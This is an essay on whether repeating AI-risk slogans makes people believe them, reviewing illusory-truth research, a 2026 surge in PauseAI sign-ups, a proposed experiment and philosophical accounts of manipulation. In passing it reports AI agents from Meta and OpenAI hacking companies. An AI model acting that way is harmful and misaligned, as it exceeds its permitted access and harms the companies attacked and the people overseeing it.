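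In another experiment, reported in *Wiederholung und Wahrheit*, Koch and Zerback showed people several election slogans and varied how often one of them appeared. Repetition made that slogan more credible, but only to people who already knew something about its subject. There was also a hint that credibility rose at first and later fell. The effect of knowledge may seem surprising, but it would make sense under the referential theory, because people who know little about a subject have few ideas for a slogan to connect. If the same holds for AI, repetition would do least for the inattentive people whom campaigners most hope to reach with a short message.

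Repetition doesn't always reduce trust in a speaker. *Repeating Statements Increases Source Credibility* (2025) reports four preregistered experiments that found the effect named in its title. The two findings are compatible if people trust a source more for statements that feel true until they notice that it is trying to influence them. We don't know when that happens in a campaign, but it probably differs between bystanders who like protests and those stuck in traffic because of one.

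Boredom may reverse the effect even without suspicion. John Cacioppo and Richard Petty (1979) played students the same persuasive message one, three or five times in a row. Agreement first rose and then fell with repetition, whether or not the message argued for something the students wanted. When the students listed their thoughts, counterarguments first became rarer and then more common. Cacioppo and Petty concluded that early repetitions give people more chance to take in the arguments, while later ones become tedious and leave them time to find faults.

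This pattern fits a long speech better than a slogan. A five-word slogan has no arguments to take in, so the first few repetitions should help less. But people usually hear a slogan at intervals of days or weeks, which is less tedious than hearing a recording five times in one sitting. The experiment therefore gives a reason to expect that a slogan's effect will eventually decline, but it doesn't show how many repetitions that would take.

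The effect also depends on how carefully people listen. Moons, Mackie and Garcia-Marques (2009) showed people weak and strong arguments once or twice, and varied how much reason they had to think about them. Repetition made both kinds of argument more persuasive when people gave them little thought, but only the strong ones when people thought harder.

On this evidence, repetition is most likely to make a bad argument for AI risk more persuasive among people who don't think the subject concerns them. Someone who takes the possibility of extinction seriously has good reason to think hard about it. But a slogan such as "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" gives only a conclusion, so careful listeners have to supply the argument themselves. Two of them could hear it equally often and disagree more than before, because one has read the case for it and the other can think only of films about killer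 robots.

Most of these studies also begin with people who have never seen the message. Koch (2017), in *A repetition-frequency-model of persuasive communication*, points out that media researchers usually show a persuasive message only once, although people outside the laboratory encounter the same messages repeatedly. Many people have already heard that AI might kill everyone. If belief grows with the logarithm of the number of hearings, as Hassan and Barber proposed, the 51st hearing adds only about 3 per cent as much belief as the second. For those people, another year of the same slogan would add very little belief through familiarity alone.

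### Believing more and caring less

Repetition may weaken the feelings that lead people to act on a campaign's message. In seven experiments with more than 3,000 people, Daniel Effron (2022) found that participants judged wrongdoing, such as misconduct by companies, to be less unethical if they had already read the same description. They also felt less strongly about it the second time. The effect disappeared when Effron told participants to judge by reason and not by emotion.

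Raunak Pillai, Lisa Fazio and Effron (2023) then tested this outside the laboratory by texting 607 Americans headlines about corporate wrongdoing. After 15 days, participants rated wrongdoing they had read about repeatedly as less unethical than wrongdoing that was new to them. Repetition also made invented cases seem truer.

The campaigns' charge that AI companies are gambling with people's lives is an accusation of wrongdoing, so repeating it could make the public more convinced that it is true but less angry about it. In a study that measured only belief, the campaign would appear to have succeeded, even if fewer people were willing to write to a politician afterwards.

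It is less clear that people would get used to a series of separate incidents in the same way. WeMove Europe's *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (August 2026) opened its case for a pause with a Meta system that had hacked a real company, which it called the third such case in a few weeks. Effron's participants learned nothing new from rereading an identical description, whereas a third hack is a new event, and readers may have good reason to find it more worrying than the first.

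Forecasts of extinction describe a future disaster rather than something a company has already done. Fear might fade with repetition as outrage does, but these experiments did not test that. Because Effron's effect depended on emotion, it would probably be strongest for messages that rely on alarm and weakest for those that give people something to work out.

### Experiments on AI messages

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested a common complaint about AI risk campaigns, that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now. In three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in total, participants read headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, its immediate harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe increased concern about catastrophe and did not reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias. Throughout, participants were much more concerned about immediate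 harms than about catastrophe.

The result shows that warnings of catastrophe can have some effect on people who read them. But because Hoes and Gilardi varied the subject of the headlines, it doesn't show what happens when people read the same warning again. A warning can inform people the first time they read it in a way that it can't the tenth time.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) were much more pessimistic about warnings of extinction. Their paper, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argues that three years of prominent warnings produced no lasting public mobilisation, and that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead. They wrote it for the Seismic Foundation, the communications agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. Seismic consists of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, so the criticism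 comes from people who share the campaigns' aims.

The paper gives three psychological reasons. People avoid thinking about their own deaths, they underestimate how fast exponential growth adds up, and they engage less with dangers unconnected to their own experience. It singles out "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" as the kind of message that may attract attention because it is bold but then lead most people to dismiss it. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that they inferred this from research on other subjects and had no direct experimental evidence about AI.

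Their strongest evidence is a test of 18 messages with 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The test had three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Jobs scored highest on average, messages about children also did well, and existential risk came last. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

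This method measures which messages people prefer, which is useful to a campaign that will buy only one advertisement, but it can't measure how much any message achieves. If a warning about jobs would persuade 12 per cent of people to sign a petition and one about extinction would persuade 11 per cent, the extinction message could still come last every time. Three messages per theme are also too few to separate the effect of the theme from the effect of the wording. One odd sentence about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health, and different sentences about extinction might have changed that theme's score too.

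The test repeated messages, though it wasn't designed to study repetition. Each participant had 60 places to fill from 18 messages, and so saw each message three or four times. Everyone saw all the messages about equally often, so the scores can't show whether people found a message more compelling as it became familiar.

Trippenbach and colleagues also used Google searches as a rough guide to public interest. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023, when leading researchers signed a one-sentence statement on the danger, but even then they were few. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported that a 16-year-old had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. They accept that search data are volatile and don't necessarily predict whether people will act.

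*The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, seems to count against the paper because it affected public opinion and policy even though its subject was mass death. Trippenbach and colleagues reply in a footnote that nuclear weapons were not abstract to that audience, who knew about Hiroshima and in many cases remembered bombed cities. The reply is reasonable, but it weakens their first reason. If people could face a film about their own deaths once the danger felt real, then remoteness was a bigger obstacle than fear of dying, and real incidents could remove that remoteness.

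### The September 2026 surge

The paper's claim that extinction warnings had not mobilised the public was probably fair when it appeared, but campaigners should no longer treat it as a rule, because ten months later people joined in large numbers after such warnings. In mid-2026, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* put PauseAI's worldwide following at thousands of supporters and volunteers after three years of work. In Britain, an organiser replying under *One year of PauseAI UK* had estimated that maybe 100 people would reliably turn up to events. Then, in September, tens of thousands signed up within days.

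It is too early to say whether the surge will last, as was also claimed. Signing up takes a minute, and the London march two months later drew at most about a thousand people.

The surge is poor evidence that repeating slogans works, because the news changed between August and September 2026 while the slogans hardly did. PauseAI had been using much the same messages since 2023. In September 2025, as it prepared for the publication of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, it told supporters that the coming weeks might be the biggest moment for awareness of the danger since the 2023 open letter calling for a pause. The book became a bestseller and its title became a chant, but the group's largest protest in the following months drew about 300 people.

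In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) compares Jacob Coxon's resignation with earlier warnings from inside the industry. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 got 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026 and wrote that "the world is in peril", got roughly 1 million in two days. Lichtenberg puts Coxon's post at more than 100 million views, although the copy Zeteo printed shows 24.1 million, about four times Leike's total.

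The public response to these warnings was modest for three years and then jumped. Familiarity alone would not produce that jump, because its effect should have been levelling off. Lichtenberg suggests two other explanations. Opposition to data centres had become a majority view in early 2026, so Coxon's warning reached people already annoyed with the industry. An availability cascade may also have started more or less by accident, for example because a few large accounts shared the post early.

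A small change in belief could still have contributed, because a campaign recruits from the most worried people. Suppose worry follows a bell curve and people join only if they are at least three standard deviations above the mean, as 0.13 per cent of the population would be. If repetition raised everyone's worry by 0.37 standard deviations, the average laboratory effect on truth ratings, 0.43 per cent would reach that threshold. The number of recruits would triple, although most people wouldn't notice the change. The example assumes that worry rises as much as truth ratings do, which nobody has shown, and it doesn't explain why the recruits would all arrive in the same fortnight.

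The news explains the timing much better. Foot linked the sign-ups to stories about AI agents hacking companies as well as to the warnings of extinction. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, add that the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown in the days after Coxon's post. Resistbot's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence and Pause Advanced AI Development!*, an open letter written by a member of the public on 10 September, begins "I am horrified to read today" and then refers to the Anthropic researchers. The writer gives the news as the reason for the letter, but people don't always know what has influenced them, and years of hearing the message could have prepared this writer to take the news seriously.

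Because of these events, we can't tell from the surge alone how much the slogans contributed to it. A break-in by an AI system gives people a reason to worry and also leads journalists to interview protesters and photograph their placards, so worry and exposure to slogans rise together even if the slogans have no effect. PauseAI's *Into the endgame* tells supporters that the threats the group had predicted "are no longer speculative", then recounts what OpenAI's agents had done. Anyone persuaded by that article could have been responding to the familiar warning, the new facts, or the apparent success of the prediction.

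Asking people how often they have heard a slogan would not solve the problem. Suppose a survey found that people who had heard it ten times were more worried than people who had heard it once. The more worried group would probably also have read more about the break-ins, and some of them would have heard the slogan so often because they were already worried and looked for news about AI.

According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 per cent. If repetition alone had raised concern, both groups should have become more worried, unless conservatives heard the warnings much less often. Politics seems to have affected how people interpreted the warnings. At the end of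 September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73 per cent of Americans concerned about a potential threat to human survival, but it asked a different question, so its figure can't be compared directly with YouGov's.

Repeating a slogan could plausibly help PauseAI even without the illusory truth effect. The group expected a triggering event to bring a sudden wave of participation, and argued that only an existing movement could turn that wave into political change. The organiser who replied under *One year of PauseAI UK* likewise expected growth to depend on what AI systems could do. On this view, three years of repeating "Pause AI" may have convinced few people, but when millions became worried in the same week, some of them already knew the name of a group they could join and what it wanted.

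### A direct test

None of the experiments described here tested whether repeating an AI risk slogan leads people to believe it. The methods for such an experiment already exist, and it would not be difficult or expensive to run.

A test of this would need 24 warnings about AI, 24 reassurances and 24 trivia statements, all of them assertions. A warning might be "A superintelligent AI would resist attempts to switch it off", and a reassurance "Engineers will always be able to switch off an AI that misbehaves". The reassurances would show whether repetition helps both sides equally, and the trivia would show whether the procedure produces the usual effect. Famous slogans such as "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" would be a poor choice because participants may already have seen them. Less familiar claims would reduce this problem but not remove it, because people may still recognise the general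 idea.

Each participant would read a third of the statements once and a third five times, and would not see the rest until the test. At four seconds per statement, this would take just under ten minutes. The researchers would rotate the statements between participants, as in the month-long British experiment. Participants would rate half of the statements straight afterwards and the other half a week later. The most informative comparison would be between the week-later ratings of new warnings and of those read five times, because an effect that fades within hours is of little use to a campaign.

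The number of people depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. For a comparison within the same people, researchers divide the average gain by the spread of gains from one person to another. If this ratio is 0.2, the number they need for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, is roughly:

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) ÷ 0.2)² = 196

That means about 200 people. Jiang and colleagues calculated that they needed 54, but they expected an effect of 0.49 and wanted a 95 per cent chance of finding it. Having the same chance of finding an effect of 0.2 would take about 325 people. If the experiment lost participants at the same rate as their second experiment, it would need to recruit about 330 people to keep 200, plus extra to allow for those who don't return after a week.

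A result close to zero would also be informative. With 200 people, the margin of error is about 0.14, so an estimate of zero would rule out an effect as large as 0.2.

The experiment would be more realistic if half of the participants learned that the warnings came from a protest group. Their ratings could show whether repetition stops helping when the source is obviously trying to persuade people, particularly if they also said how much they trusted the group and whether they felt pressured by it. But comparing two groups of people takes far more participants than comparing ratings from the same person.

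| What the experiment should detect | People needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|
| An effect of 0.2 within the same people | About 200 |
| A difference of 0.2 between two groups' effects | About 790 |
| A difference of 0.1 between two groups' effects | About 3,140 |

The last row applies if repetition has an effect of 0.2 and knowing the source halves it. A study with 200 people could then show that repeated warnings seem truer, but would have little chance of showing whether putting a campaign's name on them makes a difference.

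Measuring support for a pause would also require separate groups, because a person can rate 24 warnings but has only one view on whether governments should halt AI development. One group would read repeated warnings, and the other would read each warning once. Researchers could ask both groups how worried and how angry they felt, then offer them a real petition to sign. If the group that saw repeated warnings believed them more but signed less often, the pattern that Pillai, Fazio and Effron found for corporate wrongdoing would also apply to AI.

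A new campaign could provide a test outside the laboratory. Grace (2026), in *Memo*, proposes a group called Firebell, whose members would all endorse one fixed statement that AI is a dire threat and then "make noise" about it, perhaps by ringing bells across a city at eight every evening. If the organisers chose at random which cities started first, researchers could survey people in the early and late cities at the same time. News about AI would reach both, so a consistent difference between them would be due to the campaign. The researchers would need many cities, and online posts about the bells would reach cities that had not yet started. The surveys would also measure the campaign's whole effect, including that of telling some people about the danger for the first time, so researchers would still need the laboratory experiment to isolate the effect of repetition.

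## When repetition counts as manipulation

If an experiment showed that repeating AI warnings made people believe them, campaigners would still have to decide whether to act on that finding. Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, so the same poster can count as manipulative under some definitions but not others. Campaigns also have good reasons to repeat a claim other than making it feel true.

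### What repetition is good for

The simplest reason to repeat a slogan is that most people miss it the first time. Suppose each broadcast reaches a random tenth of the public. After ten broadcasts, 65 per cent of people have heard the slogan at least once (1 − 0.9^10), and 26 per cent have heard it at least twice. So a campaign can't reach new listeners without repeating itself to some who have already heard it.

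Repetition also helps people remember. Someone who hears once that parliament will vote on an AI bill in March will probably have forgotten by March. People can remember a message without believing it. For example, most people can recite slogans for parties they would never vote for.

A speaker who returns to the same point four times in twenty minutes shows the audience which point matters most to her. This helps listeners, even those who end up disagreeing, because they can't give equal attention to everything in a speech. Repetition similarly helps keep an issue on the political agenda, because a politician can easily ignore a demand that voters made only once.

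Finally, a crowd needs fixed words to chant together. Chanting "Pause AI" lets 300 strangers make one demand loudly enough for people inside an office to hear it, and this works even if the repetition doesn't make the demand more convincing to anyone in the crowd.

Even without the illusory truth effect, campaigns would have reasons to repeat themselves, such as reminding people of a claim or keeping an issue on the agenda. These reasons don't depend on people believing a claim because it is familiar. But the exposure that reminds people of a claim may also make it seem truer. Keeping an issue on the agenda carries an extra risk, because people judge a danger more likely when it comes to mind easily. A campaigner can therefore have a good reason to repeat a slogan and still influence people in a way they might object to.

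### Four accounts of manipulation

On one common view, an influence is manipulative if it gets its result by bypassing a person's reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) illustrates this with subliminal advertising, imagined to be far more effective than it probably is. A hidden message urges viewers to drink Coke, and they do so without having thought about it.

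Taken literally, this test counts almost nothing as manipulation. People being guilt-tripped are still deliberating, and so is someone who wonders whether a familiar slogan is true. If the test instead covers every non-rational influence, it is too broad, because it includes graphic pictures of smoking's effects and smart clothes at a job interview.

Some philosophers therefore hold that manipulation subverts reasoning without bypassing it. Massimo Renzo, whose work the encyclopedia discusses, defines it as intentionally interfering with someone's efforts to respond to their reasons. This definition fits repetition better, because trusting familiar statements can be a sensible habit when most of what people hear is true, and a campaign that repeats a claim regardless of the evidence exploits that habit. The main difficulty is that "reasons" is ambiguous. A woman who joins a march only because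 its slogan feels true may have an excellent reason to march that she doesn't know about. Whether the campaign interfered with her response to her reasons depends on whether reasons she is unaware of count.

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people are not conscious of and "couldn't easily become aware of". This explains why people who discover that someone has manipulated them often feel used. The usual objection is that plenty of manipulation happens in the open. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) gives the example of an advertisement from Lyndon Johnson's 1964 campaign, in which a small child counted flowers just before a nuclear explosion. Viewers could hardly have missed that it was meant to frighten them about his opponent, Barry Goldwater.

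Michael Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, adds that the definition makes manipulation depend on how alert the victim is. Under it, a car salesman who appeals to a buyer's pride has not manipulated anyone if the buyer sees through it, although he did the same thing he does to buyers who fall for it. Susser and colleagues can call this a failed attempt, which seems fair, but that answer doesn't cover a guilt trip that the victim recognises and gives in to anyway.

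A third account treats manipulation as trickery. Robert Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, argued that beliefs, desires and emotions each have ideals. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what a person thinks there is most reason to do, and emotions should suit the situation. A manipulator tries to move someone away from these ideals, as the manipulator understands them. Describing starving children vividly so that a listener gives their suffering its proper weight is therefore not manipulation, even if it works through sympathy. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* credits this definition with avoiding difficult debates about autonomy and rationality.

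The obvious problem for Noggle's account is sincerity. Another philosopher, Gillian Brock, asked Noggle about an advertiser who believes in the product and promotes it by non-rational means. Noggle accepted that this advertiser is not manipulating anyone, just as an eccentric who sincerely preaches that the Earth is flat is not lying, though the advertiser may still be doing wrong in some other way. This view is consistent, but it implies that two advertisers could show the same film to the same audience with the same effect, and only the one who doesn't believe in the product would be manipulating them.

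On Klenk's account, a manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without caring whether it shows that person any reasons for doing so. A rough test is whether the manipulator would have used the same method if it had revealed no reasons. Klenk first called this carelessness, but changed the word to indifference in *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) because manipulators are often very careful about their methods.

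Critics can object that Klenk's definition covers a great deal of ordinary life, including most selling and much of what parents say to small children. Klenk agrees that it is broad, but replies that manipulation in his sense is often permissible. This defends the definition but makes it less useful as an accusation, because showing that a poster is manipulative in Klenk's sense does not by itself give a campaigner a reason to take it down.

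Some philosophers also count pressure as manipulation, and the encyclopedia's opening list of manipulative tactics includes continual nagging. Nagging works by making refusal tiresome, so people can give in without being convinced. A crowd that chants outside an office all afternoon might affect the employees this way. Familiarity is different because it can make a claim more believable to people who feel no pressure.

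### One slogan in three settings

Suppose a campaign uses the book title "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" in three ways. A speaker spends twenty minutes explaining why companies can't choose what an AI system ends up pursuing, answers some objections, and repeats the title after each step. A poster at a railway station shows only the title and its writers' names, and commuters pass it every day for a month. The campaign also pays the owners of 50 social media accounts to put the title into their own words, and nobody mentions the payment.

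| Account of manipulation | Speech | Poster | Undisclosed network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subverting reason | No | Only if the campaign is counting on familiarity | Yes |
| Hidden influence | No | Depends on what has to be hidden | Yes |
| Trickery | No, if the speaker is sincere | No, if the campaign is as sure as the title sounds | Yes |
| Indifference to reasons | Usually no | Yes, unless the poster is there to lead people to the argument | Yes |

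The speech is the easiest to defend. The title may gain a little credibility from familiarity by the end, but the audience has also heard the argument and can look for its weak points. Only Klenk's account raises a problem. He discusses Moti Gorin's case of a politician who gives voters sound arguments purely because she thinks they will win her the election. Klenk thinks that in a sense she still manipulates the voters, since she would switch to any other method that worked better. That may be a fair criticism of her character, but her listeners seem to have less to complain about, because they got the reasons they needed.

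The network is manipulative on all four accounts, though for different reasons. On Noggle's, it is because the organisers want readers to think that 50 people reached the same view separately, which they know is false. They could sincerely believe their claims about extinction and still be manipulators. On the hidden-influence account, it is because readers can't see the payment or the coordination.

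The network also shows why the first account of manipulation is inadequate if taken literally. A reader who sees many apparently independent people give the same warning is right to take it more seriously. That reader is reasoning properly from false information, so nothing has bypassed their reasoning. Someone who ignores what strangers think would be safer. Experiments on false consensus suggest that many people would be taken in even if all the posts came from one account, so a network that hides its common origin has a further advantage. If each post disclosed the payment, readers could treat the 50 accounts as one advertiser.

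The accounts disagree most about the poster. For Noggle, whether it is manipulative depends on what the campaigners believe. If they are as certain as the title sounds, repeating it is not manipulation, however many posters they put up, because they are trying to give commuters a belief they regard as true. If they privately think the chance is one in five but want commuters to feel sure, it is manipulation, because they are trying to produce a belief they consider faulty.

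For Susser and colleagues, whether a repeated poster manipulates commuters depends on what has to be hidden. Commuters can see the claim, who made it and that somebody wants them to accept it, but not that it seems truer on the twentieth day partly because they have already passed it nineteen times. Reading about the illusory truth effect would not tell them how much of their own belief came from it. On a strict reading, this makes the poster a hidden influence, but clear typefaces and rhyme would also count, and the definition would cover most printed matter. It seems more sensible to require that somebody has concealed something, in which case the poster is not manipulative.

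Klenk's account gives the strongest grounds for calling the poster manipulative, because the title gives no argument. The writers' names offer some evidence for the claim, since they show that people who have studied the subject believe it. The names also help a curious commuter find the argument. The campaigners are indifferent to reasons if they only want people to remember the title, but not if they chose the poster to lead people to the argument and would replace it if it led nobody there.

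On its first day, the poster seems no more objectionable than the cover of the book. A commuter learns that two people have made an alarming forecast and can ignore it or look it up. By the twentieth day, the commuter has nothing left to learn from the poster, so any further increase in belief comes from familiarity. That is a reason to be more suspicious of later viewings, but they probably also matter less, because each adds less than the one before.

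### Reach or familiarity

Two campaign managers could put up the same poster in a station for different reasons. One wants to reach occasional travellers. The other has read the psychological research and expects daily commuters to find the title more believable by the end of the month.

The difference between the managers matters for the version of the first account that requires intentional interference. The manager who wants reach may know that familiarity will affect some commuters, but that plan would work just as well without this side effect, while the other manager's plan depends on it.

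Whether a manager wants reach or relies on familiarity matters much less for the other accounts. Noggle's test is whether the managers are trying to lead people astray, so both are innocent if they believe the title, even the one who relies on familiarity. Klenk's test is whether they care about showing people reasons. A manager can want to reach every traveller in the country without caring about that, so wanting reach doesn't make a manager innocent.

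Noggle gave intention so much weight for practical reasons. People can't follow a rule against manipulation unless they can tell when they are breaking it, and they know their own aims better than they know what is objectively true or relevant for somebody else. But this focus on intention means that outsiders can seldom tell whether someone is being manipulative. To decide whether Smith manipulated Jones into anger, Noggle wrote, we would need to know how angry Smith thought Jones ought to be, how angry Smith thought Jones already was, and what effect Smith expected to have. He concluded that it makes more sense to encourage people to examine their own motives than to set up a system of blame.

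A campaign's spending doesn't reveal its motives either. Suppose a manager can afford 900 poster viewings and must choose between showing the poster once to 900 people and nine times to 100 people. A manager who wants reach will choose the 900 people, and so would one who cared only about familiarity. In Hassan and Barber's first experiment, one exposure to a trivia statement raised truth ratings by 0.51 points and nine raised them by 0.93. If the poster worked the same way, the total gain would be 459 points from 900 people and only 93 from 100 people.

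Internal documents would be better evidence, for example a memo recommending five exposures because agreement rises after the fifth. But people can misread these too, just as they might misread the sentence "Some repetition is intentional" in PauseAI's guide for spokespeople.

Some philosophers think manipulation doesn't require a bad intention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Marcia Baron argues that it is enough to aim to get someone to do what you want while being reckless about how you do it. Kate Manne goes further with the example of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make the relatives feel guilty, and Manne thinks this is manipulation even though Joan doesn't consciously intend that effect.

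Baron's view seems more useful for campaigns. A volunteer who repeats a chant all afternoon without having heard of the illusory truth effect isn't being reckless, but a communications director might be if they know the research and never ask whether people accept the slogan only because it's familiar. Manne's view would let us accuse the volunteer of manipulation too, which seems harsh when the volunteer has hidden nothing and believes the chant.

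The hardest cases are those in which nobody decided to repeat anything. A campaign may let advertising software choose which slogan to show, to whom and how often, solely to get more sign-ups. If people sign up more after a sixth viewing, the software will show the slogan six times without anyone having thought about familiarity. Klenk's later version covers this because it replaces the manipulator's intention with the function of the method, and the software's function is to produce sign-ups, not to show people reasons. The encyclopedia also mentions the more modest solution of holding designers responsible if they did not take enough care to prevent manipulative results. A campaign that buys such advertising could meet that standard by limiting how often each person sees the slogan.

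### Two defences of repetition

One defence is that everyone who communicates with the public repeats things, including teachers, doctors, churches and AI companies, and it is implausible that they are all manipulative. This is a good answer to the charge that repetition is manipulative in itself, but it doesn't defend a campaigner who deliberately relies on familiarity to make a claim seem true.

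The encyclopedia discusses a similar argument about nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented that steer people without forcing them. Defenders of nudges argue that a cafeteria has to put some food at eye level, so it can't be wrong to choose which. The encyclopedia's counterexample is Jones, who is on a crowded underground train with a rival for the same job. Passengers can't avoid bumping into one another, but that doesn't entitle Jones to bump his rival out of the door just as it closes. Likewise, campaigns can't avoid making their claims familiar, but that doesn't excuse a campaign that plans to persuade people through familiarity instead of argument.

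The comparison exaggerates the harm, since the rival arrives late for an interview while the commuter only becomes slightly more inclined to believe a sentence. But it still shows that using an effect on purpose can be objectionable even if the effect is unavoidable in general.

Shlomo Cohen, another philosopher in the encyclopedia's survey, counts many harmless influences as manipulation, such as calming someone's insecurities to make a conversation easier. He concludes that manipulation is not even typically wrong. If critics of AI campaigns adopted a definition this broad, it would probably cover most slogans, but calling a slogan manipulative would no longer be enough to condemn it. They would also have to show something more specific, such as concealment or insincerity.

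The other defence, that slogans hide nothing because everyone knows they are slogans, may not be enough, as Klenk's examples show. Zaire works in online marketing and knows exactly why she has started to see advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She tries to ignore them, but still begins to doubt her decision not to have children. Zaire is imaginary, but the repeated sentence in the microcredit interview also raised both belief and suspicion.

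Knowing that somebody wants to persuade you is different from noticing how they are doing it. People who hear a chant can easily allow for the speaker's motives, but it is much harder for them to allow for the familiarity of the words, because familiarity makes the claim feel plausible and doesn't feel like an outside influence.

However, Riesthuis and Woods's results for opinions suggest that repeating a placard's slogan may have little familiarity effect if passers-by automatically treat it as the protesters' point of view. The defence would then succeed, though for a reason its defenders seldom give. It would be weaker for a slogan that resembles a fact, such as "half of AI researchers", than for one that plainly expresses a view. It would fail for the undisclosed network, because its readers don't know that they are looking at a slogan.

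### The charge of manufactured panic

Some critics think the alarm about AI is artificial. *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (Eastman, 2026), an article on the website Legal Insurrection, describes a march outside OpenAI and Anthropic on 18 September, during that month's surge of interest. It calls the marchers "small but vocal" and puts the word "protests" in quotation marks.

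Calling a march "manufactured" can mean that somebody organised it, that the organisers don't believe their own warnings, or that a few people have made themselves look like many. Matching T-shirts are good evidence that somebody organised the march, but that is true of nearly every march. They are no evidence of insincerity. If anything, they help onlookers see that the marchers belong to one campaign, which an undisclosed network would hide.

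Evidence that campaigners were secretly paid or privately doubted their own warnings would make the charge of manipulation much stronger. Groups backed by AI companies have accused campaigners of serving a competitor's commercial interests, which would be a reason to look for such evidence. But an ulterior motive alone would not be enough, since people can profit from a warning they believe.

Campaigners answer that they say openly what they believe. PauseAI tells its volunteers not to sound less worried than they are, and Yudkowsky and Soares deny that they exaggerate for effect. PauseAI set out its principles more broadly in *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*, written after attacks on the OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and his home. The group rejects the label "doomers", arguing that a pause is "entirely achievable", and promises to try to be "respectful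 and evidence-based, and to act in good faith". It says its chief executive and many of its staff and volunteers gave up tech careers because of the danger, which, like Coxon's resignation, is a good reason to think they mean what they say.

Sincerity is a complete defence under Noggle's account but only a partial one under the others, because a sincere campaigner can still hide who is paying for a message or not care whether people accept it for good reasons. Sincere campaigners may be more tempted than cynics to think good reasons are unnecessary when everyone's life is at stake.

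PauseAI's promise to be evidence-based is easier to check than its sincerity. One test is a heading in the same article, "Our views echo scientific consensus". The text beneath it cites Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, two of the most eminent scientists who share the group's concern. The heading is defensible if "consensus" means that many serious researchers think the danger is real, but wrong if readers take it to mean that researchers agree extinction is likely. PauseAI has reason to know that they don't agree, because the estimates in its own *FAQ* vary widely. Under Noggle's account, whether the heading is manipulative depends on which meaning PauseAI wants readers to take from it.

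## Whether the truth of the claim changes the verdict

None of the four accounts of manipulation requires the message to be false, so campaigners who defend a slogan by saying it is true, as they often do, could still be manipulating people. The slogan's truth may still matter morally. If superintelligence really would kill everyone, a poster that convinced the public through familiarity alone might prevent that, and objecting to the method could seem petty.

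There are four main positions on how much truth matters. The table compares their verdicts on a campaign that deliberately relies on familiarity. All four condemn the campaign if its claim is a bad guess that turns out to be false, but they disagree about the other cases.

| Position | True, good evidence | True, lucky guess | False, good evidence | False, bad guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth excuses the method | Acceptable | Acceptable | Wrong | Wrong |
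| Truth is necessary but not sufficient | Only if the method is also fair | Only if the method is also fair | Wrong | Wrong |
| The method is wrong whatever the truth | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| The speaker's justification decides | Acceptable | Wrong | Acceptable | Wrong |

### Repeating true claims about Covid-19

The view that truth excuses the method is most appealing in public health. In April 2020, Unkelbach and Speckmann tested whether repetition could help people believe accurate statements about the pandemic (*Mere repetition increases belief in factually true COVID-19-related information*, 2021). They took 32 statements from health agencies, the European Union and Wikipedia. Half were well known (for example, that people could catch the virus from some contaminated surfaces), and half were less known (for example, that high blood pressure predicted admission to intensive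 care).

Participants saw 16 of the statements for two seconds each, then rated all 32 from 1 (not very believable) to 7 (very believable).

| Statements | New | Repeated | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less known, first experiment (198 people) | 5.37 | 5.67 | 0.30 |
| Well known, first experiment | 6.33 | 6.39 | 0.06 |
| Less known, second experiment (200 people) | 5.26 | 5.69 | 0.43 |
| Well known, second experiment | 6.25 | 6.30 | 0.05 |

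Repetition reliably increased belief only in the less-known statements, perhaps because belief in the well-known ones was already high. Unkelbach and Speckmann hoped that people who believed the information would be more likely to follow health advice. That is plausible, but they measured only belief.

They left out false statements because they thought it would be unethical to risk giving people false beliefs about the virus. So they were willing to make a true statement more believable by flashing it on a screen, but not a false one. Most people would probably agree with them, which is some evidence that truth matters.

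*The Debunking Handbook 2020*, by Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues, recommends that a correction start with the fact, mention the myth only once, and end by repeating the fact, several times if possible. One reason is that a correction can also make the myth more familiar. *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* cites an experiment in which repeated false headlines later seemed truer to people even though the headlines had been labeled false.

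This advice assumes the speaker already knows which claims are true. Nobody can look up what superintelligence would do, in the way that a doctor can look up whether hand-washing removes a virus.

### Levy's defence of nudges

The philosopher Neil Levy offers a different defence, which would rely less on the truth of the claim to justify the method. *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* argues that well-designed nudges give people reasons, and so don't bypass reasoning. If an employer enrols staff in a pension scheme by default, staff can take this as an implicit recommendation, and following a recommendation is often sensible.

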